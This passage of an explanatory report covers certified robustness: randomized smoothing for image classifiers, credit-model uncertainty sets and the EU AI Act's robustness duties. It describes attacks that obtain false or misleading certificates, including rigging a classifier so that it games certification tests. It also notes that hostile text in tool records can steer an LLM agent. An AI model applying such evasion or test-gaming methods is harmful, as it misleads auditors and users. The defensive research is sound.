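Going from 100,000 copies to a million takes ten times as much computation and raises the limit by only 0.26. The limit also rises in proportion to the noise strength, σ, but the network then has to recognise very noisy pictures. In the 2019 experiments, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

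Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one photograph using 100,000 noisy copies of it, but 0.15 seconds to make a prediction using 100 copies. A busy service would therefore probably use the faster procedure for its customers and certify only test images, so customers would receive labels without certificates. An auditor should ask which procedure produced the published figures and which one the service runs.

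The short vote also abstains more often, on 12% of images with 100 copies compared with 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause an abstention by pushing the vote close to a tie, even with a change smaller than R. The certificate rules out a different label but not an abstention, which matters if, for example, a border gate closes whenever its camera system abstains.

The error probability α applies to each certificate separately. A service that certifies 1,000 images a day at an α of 0.001 could issue one false certificate a day on average.

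### How small the set is

Much of this research uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 224 × 224 × 3, or 150,528, colour values. If an attacker spreads a change of total size 0.5 evenly over all of them, each value changes by

0.5 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0013.

Ordinary image files store each value as one of 256 levels, so the smallest change they can record is 1/255, or about 0.0039. The average change within the radius is therefore a third of one level. An attacker restricted to such files could change about 16,000 values by one level each, or a single value by 127 levels, and stay within the radius.

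Everyday changes are much larger. Brightening the whole photograph by 1% of the scale moves it by 3.9, nearly eight times the radius. A sticker that covers 5% of the photograph and changes the values there by 0.3 moves it by about 26. Fog and slight rotations usually alter a large share of the values, so they also fall outside the set.

As Brau and colleagues note, the certificate also cannot show that the label is correct, because that would require already having the correct label.

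### Certified accuracy since 2019

A certificate applies to only one image, so developers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. This share is measured on one collection of images, so it may fall if a hospital replaces its scanner, even though every certificate the hospital receives is still true.

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, when no other type of certificate worked on images of that size and variety. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reached 74%.

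| Radius | Average change per colour value, in levels | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 1.3 | 19% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 12% | 29% |

Most of the progress came from better networks, since the formula for the radius hasn't changed. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images, to remove the noise from each copy before it reached the classifier. The cleaned copies still differ from the original photograph, so Hedayatnia and colleagues trained the classifier on the cases in which the cleaning misled it most. They tested only 100 ImageNet images, which gives the 74% a margin of error of about nine percentage points, too small to explain the gain since 2019.

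The classifier with 64% certified accuracy at a radius of 1 labels 79% of unaltered images correctly. For the 15% of images it labels correctly without certification, nobody knows whether an attacker could change the label by altering the image by that amount. So certified accuracy is a lower limit on how well a classifier withstands small changes, and the true figure may be much higher.

A second approach avoids random votes. A network's Lipschitz constant, L, limits how much its scores can change for each unit of change in the input. If a network's top two scores are 3.1 and 2.4, the label cannot change within

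R = (3.1 − 2.4) / (√2 × L),

which is about 0.49 when L is 1. The computer needs to run the network only once, and the result has no error probability. However, the easily calculated upper bound on L is useless for ordinary deep networks. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, put it at between 10³⁰ and 10¹³⁰, so developers have to design the network to keep L small.

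This restricts what the network can learn. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built such networks with one to two billion parameters and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1 from 14.2% to 22.4%. At the smaller radius of 36/255, or 0.14, they reached 41.2%. These are the best results for certificates without random sampling, but both are far below the 64% that smoothing achieves at a radius of 1. The LipNeXt network certified at a radius of 1 also labels only 41% of unaltered images correctly.

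Two other papers describe faster certification methods. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method that is 9 to 12 times faster than the leading diffusion-based methods but less accurate. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster than ordinary smoothing. The method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a simplified, locally linear version of the network. Before relying on it, an auditor should find out whether p is still a proven lower bound or only a good estimate, because the radius formula requires a bound.

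Claims to have the best result also need checking. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5, more than every method in its comparison, but Hedayatnia and colleagues had reported 56% at that radius the year before. The experiments may differ in other ways, but a developer who chooses which methods to compare against can easily come first.

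### Large certificates for wrong labels

An operator might treat a large radius as a sign that a label is trustworthy. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) shows how an attacker can exploit this. The attack makes changes far larger than the certified radius but keeps them smooth and avoids strong shifts in colour, so the image still looks natural. It also tests each version on hundreds of noisy copies and adjusts it until nearly all of them get the same wrong label. The certification procedure then issues a certificate for that label because a large majority of noisy copies receive it.

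In one case, a smoothed classifier labelled an altered picture of a black swan as a hook and certified the label. The certificate was true, because small changes to the altered picture would not have changed the label. It covered pictures close to the altered one, but the original was not close enough to be included.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, the altered images received larger certificates than the natural ones at every noise level. At a noise level of σ = 0.5, the average radius was 0.65 for altered images and 0.47 for natural ones. If the radii roughly follow a bell curve, an operator who accepted only images with a radius above 0.47 would reject about half of the natural images and accept nine in ten of the altered ones.

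The results on ImageNet were weaker. The altered images had slightly larger radii than unaltered ones with σ at 0.25 (0.31 against 0.30), but smaller radii with σ at 0.5 (0.38 against 0.61) and at 1 (0.64 against 1.04). To save computing time, Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of 999 target labels, so an attacker who tried more might do better. Even so, the experiment rules out using the radius as a general test for tampering.

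Certificates can also help an attacker find adversarial examples. In *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), Cullen and colleagues report that an attack guided by certificates found small adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks, and that the typical change to an image was more than 10% smaller. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They also argue that a missing certificate is the only reliable signal for an operator. An operator can send images without certificates to a person for review, but shouldn't skip other checks on the rest.

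### When rounding makes a certificate false

The swan's certificate was misleading but true. Rounding, which the proofs ignore, can make a certificate false.

Voráček and Hein showed with a single line of code that rounding can make a robustness certificate false. Their function takes a number x, subtracts 210/255, adds it back and checks whether the result equals x. In exact arithmetic it always does. On a computer, rounding makes the result depend on how x was produced. The check succeeds practically every time if x is 210/255 plus noise, but only about 46% of the time if x is 0 plus noise. When the standard smoothing procedure is applied at 210/255, every noisy sample gets the same label and the procedure certifies a radius of 1.26, even though 0 is only 0.82 away and gets the other label.

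They then used the same trick on images. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, divided into two classes, they constructed a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at a radius of 3, even though every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could combine this classifier with an ordinary one and use the rigged classifier only for images very close to the known test set. The product would pass the certification test and behave normally on all other images. Voráček and Hein compare this to the diesel scandal, in which cars detected the laboratory test and reduced their emissions. A regulator can defend against such cheating by testing on images that the developer has never seen.

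They also proposed a repair, which draws the noisy image directly from a list of whole-number colour values with precisely calculated probabilities, instead of adding noise to an image and letting the computer round the result. The certified accuracy of an ordinary classifier stayed within half a percentage point of the old figures. The time per certificate for ImageNet images rose from 8.65 to 8.67 seconds when the procedure reused the same noise for every image, and to 129 seconds when it generated fresh noise for each. Reusing noise is legitimate, but one unlucky batch could invalidate many certificates at once.

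Voráček and Hein had to build their faulty classifiers on purpose and found no serious errors in ordinary smoothed ones. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked unmodified models that had other types of certificate. They looked for altered inputs just inside the certified radius, sometimes by less than a trillionth. When they measured the size of a change with ordinary software, which also rounds, they broke more than half of the certificates for randomly generated linear classifiers and up to 15% for a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. With a strict measurement, the success rates were lower but still above zero.

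An error of a trillionth hardly matters to someone who uses a digit reader, but rounding errors can grow with the number of inputs and operations. Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a small safety margin from every radius therefore does not reliably fix the problem, and that some attacks still work after subtracting 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, in which the computer calculates a lower and an upper limit at each step, always rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up.

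The program that issues the certificates can have the same fault. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a network with two tiny weights for which an earlier certifier calculated a Lipschitz constant of 0. A constant of 0 would mean that no change to the input could affect the scores, but this network's label changes when the input goes from just above zero to just below it. The replacement certifier, which its developers proved correct, calculates a small positive bound instead.

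Szász and colleagues proved that interval arithmetic correctly encloses the result of the ideal network, and also the result of a real computer if one knows the order in which that computer adds the numbers. But graphics processors often vary the order from run to run, and they know of no verification method that is sound under those conditions. One way to avoid the problem is fixed-point arithmetic, which uses a set number of decimal places and has a known maximum rounding error. For other systems, an auditor should at least record the hardware, software and number format behind a certificate, and repeat some of the tests on the machines that customers will use.

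### Is a small proven set worth having?

Supporters of certificates can reply that most alternatives have a worse record. When an attacker breaks an ordinary defence, its published robustness figure is no longer valid, whereas a sound certificate still holds. Most of the broken defences also failed against small pixel changes, which is the problem certificates solve.

That is a good argument for certificates over other promises about small changes. It is a weaker argument for installing a certified classifier, because smoothing costs accuracy and computing time. Suppose that an ordinary classifier labels 85% of images correctly and fails on every attacked one. The 2025 classifier labels 79% correctly, and at least 74% under attacks of size 0.5 or less. If a is the share of attacked images, the two have equal accuracy when

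0.85(1 − a) = 0.79(1 − a) + 0.74a,

which gives an a of 7.5%. If attackers alter fewer than that, the ordinary classifier may well make fewer mistakes overall. An attacker chooses which mistakes to cause, though, so a filter for illegal images might justify the loss of accuracy when an app that sorts holiday photographs would not.

The calculation also assumes that attackers make changes no larger than 0.5, but an attacker who can use a sticker or a smooth shadow has no reason to stay within that limit. The certificate doesn't cover those changes, so evidence that the classifier withstands them has to come from ordinary testing, as it does for any other classifier. Developers should therefore publish certified accuracy next to the results of tests with rotations, patches and bad weather, and name the attacks they tried.

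### Language models and agents

Text doesn't fit easily into a ball of small changes, because a word can't be changed by 0.0013 and inserting "not" into a sentence can reverse its meaning. The Lipschitz approach is also hard to apply because language models rely on a component called attention, whose sensitivity is hard to limit, as Hu and colleagues note. Researchers have therefore certified narrower systems, using sets of changes that they can list or measure.

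*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a language model that looks for intruders in network traffic. It adds noise to measured features of the traffic, so the certificate covers small changes to those measurements, not every message an intruder might send. The certificate limits the total (Euclidean) distance across all features, while the test attacks limited the change in each feature separately to 0.05 or 0.15. With 16 features, a change of 0.15 in each gives a total distance of 0.6. The model's accuracy under these attacks exceeded its certified accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. But the attacks were designed for a different model, so attacks designed for this one might succeed more often.

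In *CAGE*, Delattre, Wang and Cao (2026) certify a decision by an AI agent that uses software tools. They consider smoothing infeasible for a classifier that reads the agent's whole transcript. Their method instead checks only the structured record that a tool returns, such as a source and a risk score, before the agent may act on it. The certificate covers every record that differs from the one received by at most one labelling error and a limited drift in the numbers.

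In one example, an agent wants to approve a transaction with a risk score of 0.46. The record lists a credit check as the source, for which the limit is 0.60, but the source could actually be a sanctions screen, for which the limit is 0.52. The true score could also be up to 0.10 higher. Neither error alone would put the score over the limit, since 0.56 is below 0.60 and 0.46 is below 0.52. If both occur, the score of 0.56 exceeds the limit of 0.52. The method checks each possible source with the highest possible score, finds this case and sends the decision to a person.

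A certificate for a wrong source and a separate one for a drifting score would both have been valid here, and the approval would still have been unsafe. Delattre and colleagues prove that such certificates cannot simply be combined. A developer who presents one certificate for each type of error has therefore not shown that the system is robust to both errors at once.

They set the allowed drift at the 95th percentile of the drifts measured in tests with deliberately introduced faults, so about one in 20 of those drifts was larger than the certificate allows. They consider it enough to allow for one labelling error when faults are accidental, but recommend allowing for two if an attacker can cause them. The set excludes invented identities and hacked data sources.

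The check also ignores any free text that comes with a record, so hostile text cannot make it approve an action. The text can still lead the agent to propose the wrong action, and the check will allow that action if the policy permits it. The certificate covers the policy itself when the policy exists as executable rules. If developers have instead trained a network to imitate the policy, the certificate covers only the network, and they have to measure separately how closely the network matches the policy.

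## A credit model guaranteed against changes in its data

A robustness certificate for an image covers small changes to one input. A lender worries more about a change in its borrowers as a whole, because next year's may default more often than last year's. To guard against this, the lender can use an uncertainty set made up of data distributions, each of which describes how common every type of borrower and outcome is. Distributionally robust optimisation then chooses the decision that does best under the worst distribution in the set:

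choose x to minimise the largest value of E_Q[loss(x)] among all Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ.

Here x is the decision, such as which applicants to accept, and P is the distribution in the lender's records. Q is a possible future distribution, and E_Q[loss(x)] is the average loss if Q turns out to be correct. D measures how far Q is from P, and ρ is the radius of the set. The average loss will not exceed the calculated maximum as long as the future distribution is within ρ of P.

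### Two ways to measure a shift

The Kullback–Leibler distance compares how common each outcome is in the two distributions:

D(Q‖P) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of outcome i in the records and qᵢ is its share in the possible future. A loan has only two outcomes, default and repayment, so with a default rate of p in the records and q in the future,

D = q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q) / (1 − p)].

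Suppose p is 2%. If q is 4.28%, the first term is 0.0326 and the second is −0.0225, so D is about 0.01. Any higher default rate gives a larger D, so 4.3% is the worst case within a radius of 0.01. A radius of 0.05 allows a default rate of 7.8%, and 0.10 allows 10.9%. Even a radius of 0.01 allows the default rate to more than double, because defaults are rare.

The order of the two distributions also matters. Swapping P and Q in the formula means a radius of 0.05 allows a default rate of 9.9% instead of 7.8%. Kurtz and van Parys use the reversed order in one of their examples, so an auditor who sees only "Kullback–Leibler, radius 0.05" doesn't know what the guarantee covers.

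The distributions in a Kullback–Leibler set differ from the bank's records only in how much weight they give each type of case. At a radius of 0.05, the worst distribution gives every defaulted loan 3.9 times its original weight and every repaid loan 0.94 times. No distribution in the set can include a type of borrower who never appears in the records, because its distance from them would be infinite. If the bank has never lent to self-employed people, the guarantee doesn't cover them, however large the radius.

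The Wasserstein distance instead measures how far the data points have to move:

W(Q, P) = the smallest possible average of ‖ξ − ξ′‖,

where each data point ξ in P moves to a point ξ′ so that the points together form Q. Take the earlier credit scorecard, which predicts defaults of 11.1% just below 80% utilisation (the share of available credit already drawn) and 15.7% from 80% upwards. Suppose that a tenth of borrowers are at 75%. Moving them all to 80% takes five percentage points each, or half a point averaged over all borrowers, and raises the predicted default rate by 0.46 points. A Wasserstein radius of half a point therefore includes this shift.

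Such a set can include borrowers unlike any in the records. But if the distance counts only utilisation, the set leaves out a recession in which people with the same utilisation default more often. The distance also depends on the units, so a radius in dollars of debt can't be compared with one in percentage points of utilisation.

### What a larger radius costs

Consider a lender with three groups of applicants, whose past default rates are 1%, 2% and 4%. Each group wants to borrow $100 million. The lender earns 5% on loans that borrowers repay and loses half the money on loans that default, so it breaks even when

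0.05(1 − q) = 0.5q,

which gives a default rate of 9.1%. The table shows the worst-case default rates if the lender applies the same Kullback–Leibler radius to each group.

| Radius | 1% group | 2% group | 4% group | Groups worth lending to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | All three |
| 0.01 | 2.7% | 4.3% | 7.1% | All three |
| 0.05 | 5.5% | 7.8% | 11.5% | 1% and 2% |
| 0.10 | 8.1% | 10.9% | 15.4% | 1% only |

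If the lender accepts the 2% group anyway, it can hold more capital to cover the worst-case average loss. It expects to lose $1 million on these loans in a normal year, and it needs about $1.1 million on top of that at a radius of 0.01, $2.9 million at 0.05 and $4.5 million at 0.10.

At a radius of 0.10, the lender rejects the whole 4% group, although 96% of them would repay if nothing changed. It also gives up about 60% of its expected profit. At a radius of 0.01, it accepts everyone but loses $3.9 million if defaults rise to the levels in the bottom row. The radius therefore determines who gets a loan as well as how safe the lender is, and the rejected applicants have no say in choosing it.

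### Measuring model risk with the same sets

A bank can also use an uncertainty set to measure its exposure to a wrong model without changing any decision. Breuer and Csiszar (2013), in *Measuring Model Risk*, proposed measuring a portfolio's model risk as its largest expected loss over a set of plausible distributions. Glasserman and Xu (2014), in *Robust risk measurement and model risk*, start from a baseline model and find the largest error that a limited departure from it could cause in a risk measure. For the 2% group at a radius of 0.05, that error is $2.9 million, the difference between the worst-case average loss and the expected loss.

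An ordinary sensitivity test changes one input at a time, such as the unemployment rate. A distance-based set also includes changes that nobody thought of listing, for example in how often borrowers default together. With the Kullback–Leibler distance, the worst distribution gives each simulated outcome a weight proportional to

e^(λ × loss),

where λ grows with the radius. The bank can therefore reuse simulations it has already run and doesn't need to invent new ones. It can also look at which outcomes gained the most weight, which tells it where the model is most vulnerable.

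Glasserman and Xu add that choosing a portfolio amplifies the effect of model error. A bank that picks the loans with the best predicted returns will tend to pick those whose risk the model underestimates, so the error is likely to harm its portfolio more than it would harm a random selection of loans.

### Choosing the radius

One method sets the radius using a statistical confidence bound. If 200 of 10,000 independent loans defaulted, the 95% confidence interval for the default rate reaches up to about 2.3%, which corresponds to a radius of 0.0002. With a million loans, the radius would be even smaller. This radius allows for an unlucky sample but not for a change in the economy, and more records from the same calm years won't help. Faulty records are another limit. Kurtz and van Parys explain that if a share ε of the data is corrupted, the error margin for an average includes a term proportional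 to √ε that doesn't shrink as the data grow.

Economists have a second method. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, build the set from models that are hard to tell apart from the baseline with the data available. They measure this by the detection-error probability, the average chance that a statistical test picks the wrong one of two models. A coin toss would be wrong half the time. For N independent loans and default rates p and q, the same kind of bound gives

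detection error ≤ ½ [√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))]ᴺ.

With 100 loans, the bound is 40% for telling a rate of 2% from one of 4.3%, 18% for telling it from 7.8%, and 7% for telling it from 10.9%. A lender that wanted to guard against every rate with a bound of at least 10% would choose a radius between 0.05 and 0.10. With 1,000 loans, the bound for 4.3% is below 6%, so the radius would be less than 0.01. But loans in the same year share one economy, so 1,000 of them contain much less information than 1,000 independent loans would. This justifies a larger radius.

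Economists first used this reasoning to explain asset prices. According to QuantEcon's online lecture *Doubts or Variability?*, one well-known model could explain why shares earn so much more than safe bonds only if investors had a risk-aversion parameter of about 50 or 75, which many economists find implausible. Modest doubts about the model affect prices in much the same way as such high risk aversion. The method suits a baseline that may have been slightly wrong all along. But it doesn't cover a sudden recession next year, which falls outside the set because it would be easy to detect once it started.

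A lender can also measure past shifts. If the default rate is normally 2% but reached 5% in the worst year on record, the distance between the two is 0.016. This method allows for a changing economy, but it assumes that the next change will be no larger than the largest one so far. A similar assumption about bank runs would have failed at Silicon Valley Bank, where customers withdrew money far faster than any earlier run would have suggested.

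Conformal prediction uses past forecasting errors to choose the size of the prediction set. Suppose a lender has forecast its default rate for 19 years and recorded how far off it was each time. If the 19 past years and next year are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 20 errors is equally likely, next year has a one-in-20 chance of having the largest error. A margin as wide as the largest past error therefore has at least a 95% chance of covering next year's default rate. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the forecasting model.

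Exchangeability is still a strong assumption. It rules out a trend, a new type of customer or a change in lending rules, and it conflicts with the tendency of good and bad economic years to come in runs. Nineteen years also contain few recessions. The 95% figure is valid if next year is like a random draw from the same collection of years, but a regulator usually wants to know what happens when it isn't.

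### When the radius is wrong

Experiments by Kurtz and van Parys show that a system's good results may have little to do with its guarantee. They simulated a buyer who must meet a requirement at the lowest cost by choosing among 50 items with uncertain prices. They combined five such problems with five data sets of 5,000 observations each, using 80% of the observations to make decisions and 20% to test them.

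Ordinary robust optimisation gave the best balance between average and worst-case costs when its uncertainty set had a small radius. But when the data followed a bell curve, these small sets contained none of the test observations and none of the observations used to make the decisions, because with 50 uncertain prices, at least a few are nearly always far from their averages. The decisions worked well in tests, but the guarantee applied to none of those cases. An auditor can easily check for this by asking what share of recent cases fell inside the set.

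Their alternative, globalized adversarial regret optimization, considers a range of radii instead of a single one. For each radius, it compares a decision's worst-case cost with the lowest worst-case cost any decision could achieve. It then chooses the decision that keeps this gap smallest over the whole range, though the user can allow a larger gap at larger radii. The lender above could compare its three policies this way, using the worst-case profits in the table, given in millions of dollars.

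| Radius | Lend to all three groups | Lend to the 1% and 2% groups | Lend to the 1% group only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.2 | 8.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 7.3 | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| 0.05 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.10 | −3.9 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

Lending to everyone is the best policy at radii of 0 and 0.01, but at 0.10 it is $4.4 million worse than the best one. Lending only to the 1% group is $6.7 million worse than the best policy if nothing changes. Lending to the 1% and 2% groups is never more than $2.8 million worse, so the method would choose it.

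In the purchasing experiment with bell-curve prices, the method balanced average and worst-case costs better than its competitors at most settings. Its guarantees were also tighter across nearly the whole range in which test observations fell. It took about six seconds on average, while the others took about one second or less. When a few prices were extreme, the method had higher worst-case costs at some settings than most of its competitors. All the data were simulated, so it is too early to expect the same gains in lending. Kurtz and van Parys don't promise that the gap will be small, but a large gap is informative because it means that no single decision does well at every radius.

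Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, also question the habit of fixing one level in advance, such as 95% coverage. A standard conformal method starts with an acceptable risk and finds a set to match. Theirs starts with a set and estimates two things: how often the outcome falls outside it, and how much more the cautious decision costs than the best decision in hindsight, which they call regret. If k of n past cases fell outside the set, the estimated risk of falling outside is

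(k + 1) / (n + 1).

As a precaution, the formula counts the next case as a miss, so two misses in 49 cases give an estimate of 6% instead of 4%. Repeating the calculation for many radii produces a curve from which the decision-maker can choose.

Zhou and Zhu tested the method on four standard problems, including choosing an investment portfolio and ordering stock before demand is known, with up to 50 past cases. Simple averages of past results often underestimated the risk or the regret, while the new estimates were too low much less often. Three common methods that aimed to leave at most 5% of outcomes outside the set achieved low risk but high regret. Whether this makes them too cautious depends on how one weighs risk against regret, and Zhou and Zhu fixed those weights beforehand. Their experiments also count only the decision-maker's own regret, which for a lender includes lost profit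 but not the harm to a customer who takes on a loan they cannot repay.

The method's basic guarantee holds on average over many repetitions. For a single data set, the paper adds a margin to the estimated risk, which makes the estimate valid with a stated confidence if the cases are independent. At 95% confidence, the margin is about 25 percentage points with 50 cases and 1.4 points with 10,000. A developer with a few dozen test cases therefore can't use the method to show that outcomes will rarely fall outside the set.

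The guarantee can also fail if the decision-maker picks a radius after looking at the curve, because the radius with the best figures may have them partly by luck. Zhou and Zhu solve this by splitting the data at random, choosing the radius with one part and reporting the risk from the other. Each step then has fewer cases, but the reported figure is valid again. Auditors should ask when a developer chose the radius and which data it had seen by then.

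### Who should choose it

A lender has reason to prefer a small set, because it can then hold less capital and lend to more people. German banks had a similar incentive when they underestimated default risk in the models that determined their capital. A small radius can still be right, such as for a short loan in a stable market, but the lender should have to justify it to somebody who doesn't profit from it.

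A regulator could set the radius itself, which would make firms easier to compare, but the same radius can allow very different changes. A Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.05 allows a 1% default rate to be multiplied by up to 5.5, but a 4% rate by only 2.9. The regulator would also have to prescribe the distance, the variables and their units, and the data that define the baseline. That seems manageable for a standard product such as a credit card, but not for AI systems that do very different jobs.

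Requiring results at several sizes is more practical. Kurtz and van Parys note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires probability assessments at three levels, and that NASA encourages a full curve of how likely losses are to exceed each amount. The lender's table of worst-case profits is a simple version of this. It shows that lending to everyone becomes unprofitable somewhere between 0.05 and 0.10, which a single result at 0.01 would not have shown. The extra calculations take little computing, though the firm can still choose a distance or baseline that makes its results look better.

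The regulator could also ask for the smallest shift that breaks the model, much as a reverse stress test looks for the events that would ruin a bank. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define a system's stability as

I = the smallest D(Q‖P) for which the average loss under Q is at least y,

where y is the limit of what is acceptable. If y is the lender's break-even point, the answer is 0.12 for the 1% group, 0.07 for the 2% group and 0.025 for the 4% group. Namkoong and colleagues argue that people find it easier to agree on a tolerable loss or error rate than on a radius. They compare this to the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, which was convincing partly because only an unrealistically strong hidden factor could have explained it away.

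Ordinary accuracy figures don't show this kind of fragility. In one of the paper's examples, two models trained on 2015 data to predict who uses healthcare were almost equally accurate on other data from that year, but their accuracy diverged sharply in later years. In the paper's two case studies, the designs that scored best on stability kept performing well under a range of shifts in the data.

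Other researchers have broadened the idea. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, include corrupted data as well as changes in the mix of people. Gupta and Rothenhäusler's *The s-value* (2021) applies the idea to statistical findings, for example by measuring the smallest shift that would make the link between high utilisation and default disappear. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) calls such measures more intuitive than worst-case results, because nobody has to specify the size of the set first.

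The breaking point is hard to estimate when the failure is severe, because it then depends on rare cases. Normally, four times as much data halves the error. Namkoong and colleagues prove that beyond a certain severity the error shrinks more slowly, whatever the method, so halving it might take 16 times as much data. Because their measure uses the Kullback–Leibler distance, it also cannot detect that a model would fail on people missing from the records.

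For most AI systems, a regulator would do best to ask for the smallest breaking shift and the results at a few prescribed shift sizes, all in familiar terms. A board or a customer can judge the statement "Defaults can rise from 2% to 9% before these loans lose money", but not "stable up to 0.07". The firm should not choose the limit y alone, because a lender that declared a 15% default rate acceptable could report a breaking shift of 0.18 instead of 0.07 for the same loans.

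## The robustness duty in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the main law that could oblige a lender to disclose how large a change in its borrowers its credit model can withstand. Apart from bans, the Act's strictest duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness but not systems that detect fraud. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or uses it under its own name. A company that uses a system is a deployer, so a bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer. Large companies that breach these duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

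### What the duty covers

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The article contains no figures, but it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement.

Machine-learning researchers usually count protection against adversarial examples as robustness, but Article 15 puts it under cybersecurity. In the article, robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. A randomized smoothing certificate for an image classifier is therefore evidence of cybersecurity, and a provider that offers nothing else has not shown robustness in the legal sense. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares the article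 with machine-learning research and finds shortcomings in its provisions on both robustness and cybersecurity.

A lender's main worry, a recession, fits neither description well. It is not an error or a fault, and calling it an inconsistency stretches the word. A supervisor could probably still argue successfully that the duty covers recessions, because Recital 75, part of the Act's preamble, also mentions unexpected situations, and a model that works only in good years hardly performs consistently throughout its lifecycle. The argument would be easier to make if the article mentioned changes in the population.

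### Which provisions reveal the conditions

The Act spreads information about a robustness claim's uncertainty set, the conditions it covers, over several provisions.

| Provision | What the provider must state | Main reader | Is the uncertainty set disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Accuracy levels and the metrics behind them | Deployer | No, it stays implicit |
| Article 13 | Tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect them | Deployer | Partly, as a list of exceptions |
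| Annex IV | Design assumptions, test data, metrics, test reports and limits on performance | Authorities | Mostly, but in pieces |
| Article 25, as amended in 2026 | Known limitations and failure modes | A company that turns the system into a high-risk one | Partly, as a list of exceptions |

Suppose a bank replaces the small scorecard described earlier with a neural network that also uses income, occupation and payment history. The bank tests it on pairs of borrowers, one who repaid and one who defaulted. In 80% of the pairs, the network gives the better score to the borrower who repaid. Under Article 15 alone, the bank could declare that 80% figure and nothing more.

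Article 13, on the instructions for use, goes further, but a bank might try to satisfy it by adding that economic conditions may affect accuracy. A much more useful statement would be that accuracy stayed above 76% in every test year with a default rate of up to 5%, and that nobody had tested the network on self-employed applicants. Article 13 doesn't clearly require that much detail. It covers circumstances that may cause problems, not the limits within which the tested performance holds, so a reader can't tell whether an unlisted circumstance is safe or just untested.

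Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the assumptions behind key design choices, the main characteristics of the test data, and an explanation of why the chosen metrics suit the system. An auditor could assemble an uncertainty set from these items, but the provider does not have to combine them into one claim with conditions and a limit. The documentation is meant for authorities and outside assessors, so a lender that buys the network and is deciding whether to use it for self-employed applicants has to rely on the instructions.

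Providers of credit-scoring systems must also file those instructions in a public EU database, where a consumer group could compare the limits that different lenders state. This gives regulators a good reason to insist that providers state conditions in the instructions and not only in the technical file.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed two of these duties when it amended the Act in July 2026. Smaller companies may now provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission still has to design. The form should keep the line about assumptions, because a developer can fill it in within minutes, while anyone else would find it hard to reconstruct the assumptions years later.

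The other change concerns companies that turn somebody else's system into a high-risk one, for instance by using a general chatbot to assess borrowers. The original provider must tell them about the system's known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk use. A chatbot's developer can't reasonably be expected to know how it fails at a job it was never meant to do. But a bank that ignores such a restriction is using the system outside its stated conditions and gets the least information about those conditions.

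### When the duty applies

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Lawmakers delayed the duties mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported that deployers still had to tell customers about chatbots from August 2026.

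Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit before that date, later units of the same model are exempt too.

This exemption makes sense for a machine that does the same job for years, but it fits a credit model poorly. A bank could introduce one in November 2027, leave its design alone for a decade while its customers change completely, and never come under Article 15. The bank might hesitate to improve the model, because a significant improvement would end the exemption. The US bank guidance of 2011 treated a change in customers as a source of model risk even if the model itself had not changed.

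### What a harmonised standard does for a provider

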